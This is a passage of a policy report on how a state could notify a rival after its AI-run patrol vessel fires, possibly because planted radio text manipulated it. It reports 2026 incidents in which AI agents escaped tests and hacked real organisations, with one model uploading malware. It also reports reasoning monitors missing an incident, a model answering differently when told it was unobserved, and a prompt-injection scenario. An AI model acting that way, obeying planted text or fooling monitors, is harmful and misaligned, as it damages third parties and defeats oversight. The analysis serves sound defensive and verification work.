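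Manipulation comes slightly closer to being covered. According to Stanciuc, Nikkei reported before the September talks that the Americans intended to raise cyberattacks directed by AI and the misuse of AI agents. Neither subject appears in the published texts. Bessent later described a government giving notice of a serious incident involving its own models. This fits State A's case well, because the agent is State A's no matter who planted the text. It fits less well if the vessel runs a model that a company in State B developed and released for anyone to use, since each government could then say that the other should have given notice.

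Notification is harder when the sender suspects the recipient. In the CNBC interview Bessent also called Chinese AI models "dangerous" and said that people were using them in cyberattacks. His government might well suspect China if someone manipulated an American agent, and nothing public indicates whether it could use the channel to say so. Until the two governments settle these points, an American or Chinese duty officer whose vessel has just fired would do better to use the Defense Telephone Link and the embassies. The officer would at least know where to send the message, although China has left American calls unanswered before.

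## What could a state know about its own agent in the first hours?

A few minutes after the shot, State A could probably say which vessel fired, roughly where it was and whether anyone had recorded an order to fire. It would need hours to find out what the agent had read, and perhaps weeks to establish whether planted text caused it to fire. The best evidence on timing comes from civilian AI agents that got into real organisations' computers during tests and research tasks in 2026.

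| Time since the alarm | What State A could know | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Which vessel fired and where; whether the records contain an order; whether the vessel still answers commands | A working link, sensors that the agent does not control, and a duty officer who can see the orders |
| Hours | What the agent read and did; whether sister vessels are behaving oddly | Complete logs stored ashore or a surviving vessel, and staff cleared to read them |
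| Days to weeks | Whether planted input caused the shot | The exact model and inputs, and a supplier who can help |
| Weeks, months or never | Who planted the input | Intelligence, and records that other companies and states hold |

These times run from the moment somebody raises the alarm. State B's sailors will report a gunshot at once, but an agent that copies or deletes files on a rival's network could go unnoticed for months.

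### How long did AI companies take in 2026?

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a closed test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face had already spotted the intrusion and recognised it as the work of an autonomous agent, according to SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'*.

Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models got into the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic later found a fourth case.

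Irregular, the outside company that ran those exercises, also ran the test in which Google's Gemini models hacked three companies, according to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026). *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Google learned of this at the end of July but thought it did not have to tell the public. When Meta disclosed a case of its own, it likewise blamed an evaluation partner's mistake, according to *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026).

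The fullest record concerns an OpenAI agent researching medical spending. It failed to get into one Australian institute's data and then hacked a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

| Incident | Event | Company knew | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
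|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, three cases | April at the earliest | 23–24 July | 27 July, though one organisation was still out of reach on 30 July | 30 July |
| Claude, fourth case | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Gemini, three companies | May | End of July | Unclear | By 19 September |
| Meta's model | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 5 August |
| OpenAI's agent, Medicare portal | 19 June (18 June in the US) | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |

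These cases involved badly run tests or misbehaving models, and none of the companies reported that an enemy had manipulated its agent. The Claude cases did involve false input, but it came from Anthropic's own instructions.

Most of the delay came before anyone knew there was a problem. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either. Anthropic concedes that watching the logs in real time would have exposed the open connection sooner. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security said in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) that if such a well-resourced laboratory cannot see what its agent is doing, other organisations should assume that they can't either without dedicated monitoring.

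Once Anthropic started looking, it found three cases within a day and began sending notices after the weekend. OpenAI took at least 29 days to write to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. It emailed an address meant for public tip-offs, and the agency's staff did not see the message for almost 36 hours. They took until 15 September to confirm the security flaw, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI apologised on 28 September and named four Australian agencies whose systems its models had accessed in June.

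A navy should be faster than this, because somebody ought to be watching an armed vessel. But the companies had intact records and were investigating computers that were not under fire, and State A might lack both advantages.

### The first minutes

State A's duty officer would start with the vessel's position. The vessel reports this itself, so the report will be wrong if somebody has spoofed its navigation. State B's radar may locate the vessel more accurately.

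The officer can then search the electronic orders, check the rules loaded for the patrol and telephone the local commander. These checks may reveal an operator's mistake. If the officer finds no order, the accurate statement is "we have found no order to fire", because somebody may have given one by radio.

The officer can test whether the vessel still obeys by ordering it to turn away. But a manipulated agent may carry out most of its real orders, so a successful turn doesn't prove that the gun is safe. A cut-off switch on the gun that the agent cannot control, with its own sensor reporting to shore, would give much better evidence. Without one, the officer may have only the agent's own report that it has stopped firing.

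If the link to the vessel has failed, the officer can do little of this. Jamming, a broken antenna and a vessel that State B has just sunk may all look the same from shore. The officer can still check the orders and recall the other vessels.

### The first hours

Anthropic's July search is close to the best State A could hope for. The company's staff could search stored transcripts, which record each step a model took and what it read in reply, whereas State A might have to recover its records from a damaged ship. Anthropic also stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the first day, before it knew how many incidents there were. State A could likewise tell its sister vessels to hold fire before it knew the cause, although this would leave them less able to defend themselves.

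Even so, the search missed a case. It used an AI agent to review 141,006 test runs but overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found this fourth incident in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those without finding another case of similar severity. A first-day statement from State A that no other vessel is affected would deserve similar caution, since it could cover only the logs already searched.

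The vessel's log could be harder to interpret than a transcript. The Claude runs each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, while a patrol might last weeks, and the agent could have stored planted text in its notes days before it fired. The log also has to include the raw input, such as radar signals and camera images. If it records only that the agent classified a ship as hostile, investigators will struggle to tell spoofing from an ordinary misclassification.

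Raw images are large, and a vessel with a slow satellite link may be unable to send them all ashore, so the best evidence may be on board. State A may lose that evidence if State B sinks the vessel. If State B tows the vessel into port instead, State B may soon know more about the shot than State A does.

State A also needs people who understand the model and have permission to read a secret patrol log. There may be very few of them, and some may work for the supplier. A navy could clear a small group in advance and keep one of them on call, which would be a small burden compared with spending the first night on clearance paperwork.

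### Why is the agent's own explanation weak evidence?

The quickest way to find out why the agent fired seems to be reading its reasoning or asking it, though Anthropic relied on such reasoning in July and later regretted it.

The most serious doubts concern Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious program to a public software library during its exercise. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. The model had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic initially concluded that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment problems. In a longer assessment published on 9 September, Anthropic withdrew much of this and wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

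The new assessment used resampling, in which researchers restarted the model from a chosen point in the transcript, changed the evidence it saw and checked whether its actions changed. When given stronger signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. This is evidence against the explanation that it attacked only because it mistook the internet for a simulation. The researchers also showed separate copies of the model the same outputs without the preceding context, and these copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system.

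Questioning the model afterwards did not settle the matter. Its answers were inconsistent, and it admitted possible harm more readily when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. State A's investigators could face the same difficulty, since the agent's explanation might depend on how they asked.

Stated reasons can still be informative. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but wrote that the company must be part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. Its stated reason therefore seems to have influenced what it did, but the researchers needed an experiment to find this out.

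Manipulation would make the agent's explanation even less reliable. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal what it had done, whereas attackers in Dziemian and colleagues' contest often got an agent to hide the manipulation.

An AI model that helps State A read the log could be misled too. Anthropic tested monitors that look for reckless behaviour in a model's reasoning, and found that the monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated. Planted text in the vessel's log could also act as an instruction to the model reading it. State A should therefore have people examine the raw inputs from around the time of the shot, even if a machine has sorted the rest.

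Suppose the agent's log records that State B's ship fired first. State A's government wouldn't yet know whether it did, because the entry could be a true observation, a sensor error or something an attacker made the agent report. The government would be tempted to announce that its vessel had acted in self-defence, but it should check the radar and sound recordings first.

### Did planted text cause the shot?

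Finding planted text in the log would not prove that it caused the shot. The agent may have ignored the text and fired because of an unrelated fault. Engineers could test this by resampling, which means replaying the minutes before the shot many times with the text and many times without it, keeping everything else the same.

Suppose the agent fires in 30 of 100 replays with the suspect text and in none of 100 without it. The true rate without the text could still be about 3%, because a rare event may not appear in 100 trials. If the true rates were 30% and 3%, and the text never prevented a shot, it would account for about nine in ten of the shots fired when it was present. That would be strong evidence of manipulation. If the agent instead fired in five replays with the text and three without it, the engineers would learn very little.

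A state would need to run many replays because the same model can act differently from the same starting point. In one of the Claude incidents, a research model identified its target as real and stopped. When Anthropic restarted it from points in that transcript, it continued the attack in most of the replays, so its restraint in the original run may have been luck.

A replay is also a simulation, and a model may behave differently if it treats it as one. Anthropic built a copy of the Mythos 5 scenario to test newer models, which took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The company is therefore cautious about applying the results to the real world. Engineers replaying the patrol would have to reproduce the vessel's sensors and radio traffic closely, and they might not know which details mattered.

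The supplier's help could be decisive, because State A needs the exact version of the model that was on board, with the same settings, and the supplier may have replaced that version since. Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity, which requires access to the model and expertise that few navies have. Even with that access, Anthropic published its revised account almost six weeks after the first and found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. METR's separate investigation was initially set to last eight weeks. A public inquiry might therefore still be under way long after State B expected an answer.

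The last step is finding out who planted the text. The civilian cases don't show how long that would take, because none of them involved an enemy. State A might trace the text to a hacked weather service within days and still not know who hacked it. If the company that runs the service is in an unfriendly country, State A may never see its records.

### Who has to report at home?

Karson and Koh conceded that neither the United States nor China has a good system for collecting AI incident reports at home. The vessel's operators may hope to fix the problem quietly, and the supplier may already know of a weakness it has not reported.

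In May 2026 a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives proposed an AI incident reporting programme for the Defense Department as part of the draft defence bill for 2027. The defence secretary would name an official to manage the reports and to track, analyse and fix the problems they revealed. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD* (Brown, 2026), a law firm's summary, notes that no federal programme tracked AI incidents comprehensively at the time.

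The proposal covers incidents in which an AI system causes unintended harm, could foreseeably cause it, operates outside its approved guardrails or performs materially worse. The patrol vessel's shot clearly qualifies. If the agent aimed its gun without firing, that could qualify too. Such a near miss might reveal planted text before anyone gets hurt. A separate category covers exploitable weaknesses that could lead to unauthorised behaviour, so an engineer could report that an agent is vulnerable to prompt injection even if nobody has attacked it.

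Soldiers, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors could all make protected reports, but the protection for companies is fairly weak. A contractor who reports in good faith would not face adverse contract action "on the basis of that report alone", so the department could find another basis. Brown also found it unclear who would be required to report, and suggested that broad reporting rules might make companies more hesitant to share unfinished models with the government.

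When Brown's summary appeared on 27 May, the full Armed Services Committee was due to take up the bill on 4 June. A subcommittee's draft can change or disappear before both chambers of Congress agree on a final text, so the programme is best treated as a proposal that does not yet bind anyone. To be useful for an urgent notice abroad, it would also need a fast route to the duty officer, because an office that collects reports and spreads lessons can work over weeks, and State B's captains can't wait that long.

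An older proposal, *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), deals with civilian suppliers. It says that a laboratory that found its model susceptible to manipulation might tell the world, notify the government in confidence or quietly patch the model before release. The paper proposes a voluntary, confidential reporting hub, probably at the US standards agency NIST, at an estimated cost of $10 million to $25 million a year. Each report would state whether an incident arose by itself or through intentional misuse, and the hub's staff could pass credible threats to the Defense Department.

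The 2026 cases cast doubt on a voluntary system for urgent reports. OpenAI knew about the Medicare incident for about a month before it wrote to the agency, and Google did not think it had to go public. Anthropic told the organisations much faster without any apparent legal deadline, so a voluntary system can work if a company wants it to. For models on armed vessels, State A could avoid depending on the company's willingness by putting a reporting deadline and a telephone number in the supply contract.

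Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese ordered an urgent review of how the country responds to AI-related cyber incidents, and his government plans AI safety legislation in 2027. A deadline for companies would address OpenAI's month of delay, but not the nine days the warning took to reach the prime minister's office.

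## What could it share that a rival could check?

Once State A's duty officer has the facts, State A must decide which of them to send. State B has no reason to take a rival's word, and much of what would help to persuade it is secret. Before sending an item, State A can put it to four tests:

- Is it ready in time, before State B has to decide whether to retaliate?
- Is it checkable by State B's own means, meaning its sensors, records or experts?
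- Is it hard to fake for a government that did order the attack?
- Is it low in secrets, so that State B learns little about State A's forces?

The table applies them to the patrol vessel.

| Item | Ready in time? | Checkable by State B? | Hard to fake? | Low in secrets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vessel's identity and position | Minutes | Yes, with radar and cameras | Yes | Yes, State B has already seen it |
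| Recall or shutdown order | Minutes | Only its effect on the vessel | No | Yes, without the codes |
| Visible withdrawal of sister vessels | About an hour | Yes, where sensors or satellites reach | Yes, if State B knows how many there are | Partly: it shows where they were |
| Radio and navigation recordings | Hours | Yes, if State B recorded the same signals | Fairly | Partly: they show what the receivers pick up |
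| Sample of the planted input | Hours | Partly, by searching its own data | No, State A could have written it | No, the text may still work |
| Log extracts | Hours to days | Only where they overlap its own records | Not until State A commits to them | No |
| Model details | Days | Only in a joint test | Fairly, in such a test | No |
| Third-party data | Hours to days | Yes, by asking the third party | Yes, if it is independent of State A | Yes |

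The vessel's position is the easiest detail for State B to check, but State B already knows it. It is still worth sending because it identifies which vessel State A means, and a wrong position would show that State A has lost track of the vessel.

An item can be checkable and still easy to fake. Suppose State A shares the planted text and State B finds the same text in its own radio recordings. State B would know that somebody transmitted it, but that could have been State A. Sharing the text is also dangerous, because State B could use it to attack State A's agents. Model details are even more sensitive and are hard for outsiders to judge. CNAS warned in 2021 that rivals might find each other's strength harder to assess as military capability moved into software.

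### Why acts beat words

Under Bayes' rule, how far a piece of evidence should move an estimate depends on how much more often that evidence would appear if one explanation were true than if the other were. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose State B initially puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 60%. Out of 100 such incidents, 60 would be deliberate and 40 would be accidents, including malfunction, operator error and manipulation. If State A sends a bare denial after 90% of accidents and 80% of deliberate attacks, State B receives 84 denials, 36 true and 48 false. A denial therefore lowers State B's estimate only from 60% to about 57%, because a guilty government would send one almost as readily as an innocent one.

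Now suppose State A stands down by pulling back its vessels where State B can see them. It does this after 32 of the 40 accidents (80%) and 6 of the 60 deliberate attacks (10%). Of the 38 stand-downs State B sees, 6 follow a deliberate attack, so seeing one lowers its estimate of the chance of a deliberate attack to about 16%.

State B would also learn from what State A did not do. With the same numbers, State B's estimate would rise to 75% if State A sent no denial, and to 87% if State A did not stand down. So State A should still send the denial, mainly because silence would look worse.

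The result depends heavily on the assumption that 10% of deliberate attackers would withdraw. A government that wanted to fire only one warning shot would willingly withdraw afterwards. If half of deliberate attackers did so, a withdrawal would lower the estimate only to 48%. State B would then have to consider what State A gives up by withdrawing.

Political scientists call such an act a costly signal. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it in *Summary of Decoding Intentions* as a pledge or action for which a government suffers politically, reputationally or financially if it backs down. CSET distinguishes four mechanisms: a government can tie its hands with a public commitment, sink a cost at the start, accept costs that fall due later, or bear an upfront cost that it can offset over time. If State A publicly promised to keep its vessels in port, it would tie its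 hands and also bear a small cost each day the area went unpatrolled. In experiments reported in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020), each mechanism could make a signal more credible when the cost was high, but only the last worked when the cost was low. Withdrawing one vessel for an afternoon may therefore add very little credibility.

Even a stand-down that requires a major sacrifice is evidence only of State A's present intent, not of manipulation, because State A would also pull its vessels back after a software fault or a rogue officer's order. Evidence of intent may be enough for the first few hours, since State B most urgently needs to know whether another shot is coming.

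### How can State A commit to a log without sending it?

State B will eventually want to see the vessel's log, and will suspect that State A has edited it in the meantime. State A can reduce this suspicion with a hash commitment, a short digital fingerprint of the file, sent early, which later shows whether the file has changed since. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, designed such a scheme for North Korea, which could commit to a full list of its nuclear sites at the start of talks and reveal them one at a time. For the patrol log it would work as follows:

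1. State A's engineers make a copy of the log and stop changing it.
2. They add a long random number, which they keep secret.
3. They run the file and the number through a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string. A common version produces 64 characters. Changing a single character of the log would produce a completely different string.
4. State A sends the string to State B, which records when it arrived.
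5. Later, State A hands over the log and the random number. State B runs the same function and compares the result with the string it already has.

The random number prevents State B from guessing a file's contents. If a file contained only the vessel's patrol sector, and there were 500 sectors, State B could hash all 500 and see which one matched. It can't do this if every guess also has to include a long number it doesn't know.

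To cheat, State A would need two different logs with the same fingerprint. Finding them by brute force would take about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts for a 256-bit fingerprint, which is infeasible, but a flaw in the function could make it easier. Philippe and colleagues point out that researchers eventually produced two different documents with the same fingerprint under SHA-1, an older standard, as experts had expected for years. They propose combining two functions, one trusted by each side. Perry (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, does this with American and Russian standards in a system for tracking warheads. His colleagues showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

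Philippe and colleagues also have the receiving side contribute a random number, which proves that the sender made the commitment after receiving that number. This would not stop State A from taking a log that it forged last month, adding State B's new number and hashing them together.

### Releasing one part of the log

With a single fingerprint, State A has to release the whole log or nothing. A hash tree lets it release one part at a time. Suppose the log has four parts: radio text, navigation, camera images and commands to the gun. State A hashes each part with a different random number. It then hashes the first two fingerprints together, does the same with the other two, and hashes the two results into a top fingerprint. It sends State B only the top fingerprint.

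If State A later wants to release only the radio text, it sends the text with its random number, the fingerprint of the navigation part, and the joint fingerprint of the images and gun commands. State B hashes the text with the random number, then combines the result with the other two fingerprints, one at a time, to compute the top fingerprint. If the result matches the one it received earlier, the text was already in the log at that time. State B learns nothing about the contents of the other three parts.

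The tree can be much larger. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes using such trees for AI agents, cites a finding that a log of 80 million events needs only about 3 kilobytes of proof. It also notes that similar trees already protect billions of the certificates that identify websites. The underlying methods are older than most of the vessel's software, and *NovaFabric* (2026) traces them to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents.

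The tree in the North Korean scheme also has a place for each of 151,200 points on a map of the country, and most of these places hold a commitment to nothing. North Korea could therefore prove, for any point the Americans asked about, whether it had declared a site there. State A could similarly give its log one place for every second of the day, which would need a tree only 17 levels deep. If State B asked what the vessel received at 13:51:20, State A would have to open that place. It couldn't later add a message to a second that it had already committed as empty.

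Armed forces could automate the first fingerprint. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) describes a "glass box", with openly published hardware and software, that stores a time-stamped fingerprint of the engagement record whenever a remotely operated weapon fires. The record stays with its owner. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) suggests that states could start doing this before any treaty exists, if a trusted intermediary held the fingerprints.

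Those records were meant to prove that a human had ordered each attack. State A wants to prove that nobody ordered its attack, which is harder because an order may go unrecorded. Altmann also expects owners to release the records months later, when they no longer matter to the fighting. State A could send the fingerprint within minutes, but the same military caution would make it slow to release the log.

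### An unchanged log may still be false

A matching fingerprint proves that nobody changed the log after State A sent the string, but not that the log was true or complete at that moment. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Hearsay* with a coding agent. They made the software that runs the agent falsify the log while writing it, leaving out a reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. A hash chain, in which each entry includes the fingerprint of the one before, protected the log. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

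A second record, kept outside that software, exposed all 28. In a stricter test, Dai and colleagues fixed their rules before seeing any of the logs. Comparing the two records revealed 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented or rewritten entries raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. None of the 16 widely used agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. The test runs lasted at most seven minutes, so checking the records of a patrol lasting several weeks would be a much larger task.

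State A could fit its vessel with a separate recorder that the agent cannot write to. This would help State A's investigators, but State B would still be looking at two records from the same navy. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the general point that an operator's own log may reveal tampering, but others must still trust the operator. State B would need an independent record from its own ship, a satellite, or a third country's coastguard.

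*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) sorts claims by whether the evidence supports them, contradicts them or leaves them undecidable. If State A claims that "nobody ordered the vessel to fire", a single genuine order would contradict it, but no quantity of State A's own files can support it, because State A could have left the order out. Zhao proves a similar result for claims that an agent always followed a policy. State A would do better to claim that "the vessel received this text by radio at 13:51", since State B may have had a receiver listening at the time.

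State A can make its log more convincing by sending the log's fingerprint before it has seen any of State B's evidence, because it then can't tailor the log to fit. State B should therefore hold back its radar tracks and recordings until the fingerprint arrives. If State A worries that State B will tailor its evidence too, both sides can exchange fingerprints first and files afterwards.

Sending fingerprints during ordinary patrols would be better still. *aiAuthZ* (2026) explains that if a privileged insider rewrites an entire hash-chained log, only a copy of an earlier fingerprint held elsewhere will reveal it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that publishes a fingerprint of each batch of entries on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. This costs $2.30 per 100,000 entries and doesn't require the two sides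 to agree on a neutral keeper. With fingerprints already shared, State A would have had to prepare any forgery before the shot, which a government that planned the attack could still do.

Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their recorder may miss some events, and that entries written after an intruder takes over the computer cannot be trusted. Planted text is a milder case because it can manipulate the agent without giving anyone control of the recorder. The log may then accurately show what the manipulated agent did, which is what State A needs. For spoofing, the log must also include the raw signal.

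### Can secure hardware replace trust?

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that the hardware seals off from the rest. It can sign a statement of which software it is running. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes an enclave that signs a fingerprint of an agent's input and output. On the patrol vessel, such a signature could link the planted text to the order to fire.

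State A owns the vessel, so it could tamper with the enclave's chip. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one manufacturer's enclaves, explains that the design relies on whoever has physical possession of the machine not to attack the chip, and that researchers have demonstrated practical attacks of this kind. A cloud customer may accept that risk, but State B would have to trust a rival's naval dockyard, and probably a chip manufacturer in a country that it doesn't trust either. State A could also feed the enclave false input without tampering with the chip.

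Enclaves also have limited availability, though the technology is not new. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google and Amazon both sell enclaves, but neither offers enclave-protected answers through the customer interfaces for its hosted AI models.

Secure enclaves seem more useful for a joint test after the crisis. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a set-up for testing a model when the parties don't trust each other. The software is public, so each participant can rebuild it and confirm that the enclave is running that version, without relying on anyone else's verdict. State A could load its model, and State B its own test inputs, onto a machine in a neutral country. State B could then see for itself whether the planted text makes the model choose to fire. State B would also need a reason to believe that this was the model on the vessel, which is a good argument for State A to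 send the model's fingerprint on the first day.

Zero-knowledge proofs could do part of this without special hardware. Such a proof lets the receiver verify that a calculation was correct without seeing the private data in it. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, review systems that prove that a particular model, identified by its fingerprint, produced a given output from a given input. Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but making one can be slow. One system needed over 13 minutes for a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The fastest system they compare, Attestable, handles 53 tokens (pieces of words) per second with a model of 31 billion parameters. At that speed, State A could prove a few minutes of the agent's text processing on the first day, if it had the system ready. But the proof would show only how the model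 responds to the text, so State B would still need other evidence that the vessel received it.

Research on how states could verify each other's AI mostly concerns data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks for rules on data centres that use thousands of AI chips for months. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes an addition to AI chips that would act as a trusted third party between governments, in an enclosure meant to resist even a determined state. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a scenario in which states fit this addition to data centre chips. The processors on a patrol vessel would be harder for a rival to check, because they are few and their owner can take them out to sea.

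*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the mechanisms most needed for verifying treaties are also the least mature. It argues for hardware that reveals tampering, as an inspector's seal does, because it is unrealistic to expect hardware to prevent all tampering by a state. State B's engineers could inspect a seal on the vessel's recorder weeks later if they knew beforehand what an intact one looked like.

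The layers that Baker and colleagues consider most readily available are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence, none of which needs new technology. State A could offer an interview with its duty officer, though the officer might lie out of loyalty. State B's own spies could be more persuasive than anything State A sends, if they had heard State A's admirals asking each other what had just happened.

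### The first 24 hours, message by message

Suppose patrol vessel 12, one of six of its type, fires on State B's ship at 14:00. The details below are invented and assume a working link and an intact log. The drafts label each statement as known, suspected or unknown, which goes further than the 1986 nuclear convention's "assumed or established" cause.

The message at 10 minutes has to keep State B's ships out of danger:

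> This is message 1, sent at 14:10. We know that our uncrewed vessel 12 fired at about 14:02. We have ordered it to cease fire and turn west, and ordered our five other vessels of this type to hold fire. We have found no order to fire. We suspect the shot was unintended. We do not know why the vessel fired or whether it will obey us. Keep all ships at least 15 nautical miles away from it. We will send the next message by 15:00.

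State B can check the turn west by radar, and its crew knows when the shot came. State B cannot check whether State A sent the orders, but another shot from any of the six vessels would be strong evidence against the message. The statement "we have found no order" would still be true even if a local commander telephoned at 14:40 to confess to giving one. If the two states have agreed on a signal for loss of control, State A should send that too.

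An hour after the shot, State A can show what it is doing:

> Message 2, 15:00. We know that vessel 12 turned west at 14:13 and that the other five vessels are leaving the area. A sensor outside the agent's control has shown the gun's power off since 14:31. We have attached the five vessels' positions and courses, with the fingerprint of vessel 12's log up to 14:50. We suspect that a fault or outside interference caused the shot, but we do not know which, or what the agent read before it fired. The vessel fired at 14:00, not at 14:02 as we reported earlier.

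This is the stand-down from the Bayes example, and State B can follow it on radar. State A will dislike sending the positions, because if State B knew of only two of the other vessels, it would learn of three more. State A could leave out those three, but then State B might discover one later and conclude that the whole withdrawal was a trick.

State B cannot see whether the gun has power, but the direction of its barrel could be seen from an aircraft, so State A might turn the barrel away before cutting the power. State B learns nothing from the fingerprint yet, but it is useful because State A has now committed itself without knowing what State B's ship recorded. State A gives up very little by making the correction, because State B already knew the right time.

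By 20:00, State A's engineers have found something in the log:

> Message 3, 20:00. We know that the log contains a weather bulletin that vessel 12 received by radio at 13:51. The bulletin has three lines that are not in the weather service's published version. We attach the first of these lines, the frequency and the time, with proof that they belong to the log we fingerprinted at 15:00. We suspect that someone transmitted a false bulletin and that it made the agent fire. We do not know who transmitted it or whether our other vessels received it.

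State B can check the proof in seconds and get the real bulletin from the weather service. It can also search the radio records of its own ship, which was close enough to fire at and so may well have received the same broadcast. If the ship received only the genuine bulletin, State A's account becomes less likely, though a weak transmitter near the vessel could also explain that.

State A sends only one of the three lines because the full text might still manipulate its other agents. The hash tree makes this possible if each line is hashed separately. One line is enough for a search, which State B should run with ordinary text-matching software in case the line can manipulate its AI agents too.

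The message at 24 hours should say plainly what is still missing:

> **Message 4, 14:00 the next day**
>
> We know that all six vessels are in port. We also know that two of the other five received the false bulletin and that neither fired. We suspect that the false bulletin caused the shot. We are testing this and have no result yet. We do not know who transmitted the bulletin. We will give you 48 hours' notice before any of the six sails. We propose that both sides exchange fingerprints of their radio recordings from 13:45 to 14:05, and then the recordings.

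Satellites can confirm that the vessels are in port and, over the following weeks, whether State A keeps its promise about notice. The two vessels that received the bulletin and did not fire make State A's theory look weaker, because they show that the text doesn't work every time. A government inventing a story would be tempted to leave them out, so the admission may make State A slightly more believable. State B can ask for the matching entries from those two logs, but State A has had almost a day to change them. State A would have done better to send fingerprints for all six logs at 15:00 instead of leaving those two out.

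## Could a notification channel be abused or do harm?

A government that had ordered the attack could send the same four messages. One of its own ships could transmit the false bulletin, the attacking vessel would record it, and State B would receive a genuine fingerprint of the log. Even a truthful notice could do harm by helping an enemy or making both sides careless.

### Pleading manipulation after an ordered attack

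Governments can already falsely claim that an AI agent was manipulated into an attack, and the known weaknesses of these agents make the excuse plausible. An agreed form for reporting manipulation would make it more respectable.

The two states could make a false claim of manipulation less useful by agreeing that, whatever the cause of an attack, the owner must pay for the damage and withdraw the vessel and others of its type. State A would then save no money by blaming manipulation, but it might still escape retaliation, which is the main reason to lie. A rich government that wants to frighten State B's ships away from a disputed reef might also be willing to pay for repairs and go a few weeks without patrols in order to fire one shot.

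State A would lose credibility if it used the channel repeatedly. Suppose State B thinks a careful navy would suffer such a manipulation about once in ten years. If incidents came at random at that rate, three or more would happen in only about one year in 6,500. This calculation understates the chance that an honest state would suffer several incidents in a row, because an attacker who finds text that works will use it again. But an honest State A would have disarmed its vessels after the first incident. A second shot from the same type of vessel would suggest either a lie or gross carelessness, and State B would have little reason to tolerate either.

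Neither safeguard stops a government's first false claim of manipulation, which it would save for an occasion that mattered. But Miller (2020) points out in *Nuclear Hotlines* that ambiguity can help end a dispute by letting a government back down without losing face. If State A's leaders regretted ordering an attack, they could blame manipulation and stop, and State B might accept the excuse even knowing it was false. That would be unfair to the sailors who were hit, but better than a second attack.

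### When the receiver may be the attacker

State B's intelligence service might have planted the bulletin itself. It may have wanted only to send the vessel home and not expected it to fire, or it may have wanted a pretext for a conflict. In either case, State A's notification could help the service learn how well its method worked.

The manipulators would already know that the vessel had fired. They would learn from message 3 that State A's engineers found the bulletin within six hours, and which line the engineers noticed. They could use this to write text that is harder to find. The stand-down might please them even more, since three lines of text would have cleared six patrol vessels from the area. State A could send crewed ships instead, but these cost more and put people at risk.

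State A could therefore report the harm and the stand-down but withhold the suspected cause, by sending messages 1 and 2 without the words about outside interference and holding back message 3. It should write "we have a suspected cause that we are not yet sharing", because calling the cause unknown would be a lie, and a guilty State B would know it. State A could also name its suspicion in a sealed note and send State B the note's fingerprint. If State A published the note a month later, State B could confirm that State A had not invented the theory in the meantime.

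Withholding the cause makes the notice less persuasive. *Dataset on Confidence-Building Measures* (Bernauer, Brugger and colleagues, 2010) starts from the theory that information builds confidence when sending it leaves the sender more vulnerable. A notice that hides State A's weakness leaves State A less vulnerable, though the visible stand-down partly makes up for this. If State B is innocent, it also cannot search its radio recordings for text it has not seen, and its own agents may still be exposed to the same bulletin.

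Many governments would prefer the shorter notice anyway. Walker and Wehsener (2022), in *To the Point of Failure*, report that many states consider it riskier for a sensitive message to be intercepted than for it not to arrive. If a third state planted the bulletin, it might also be monitoring the channel.

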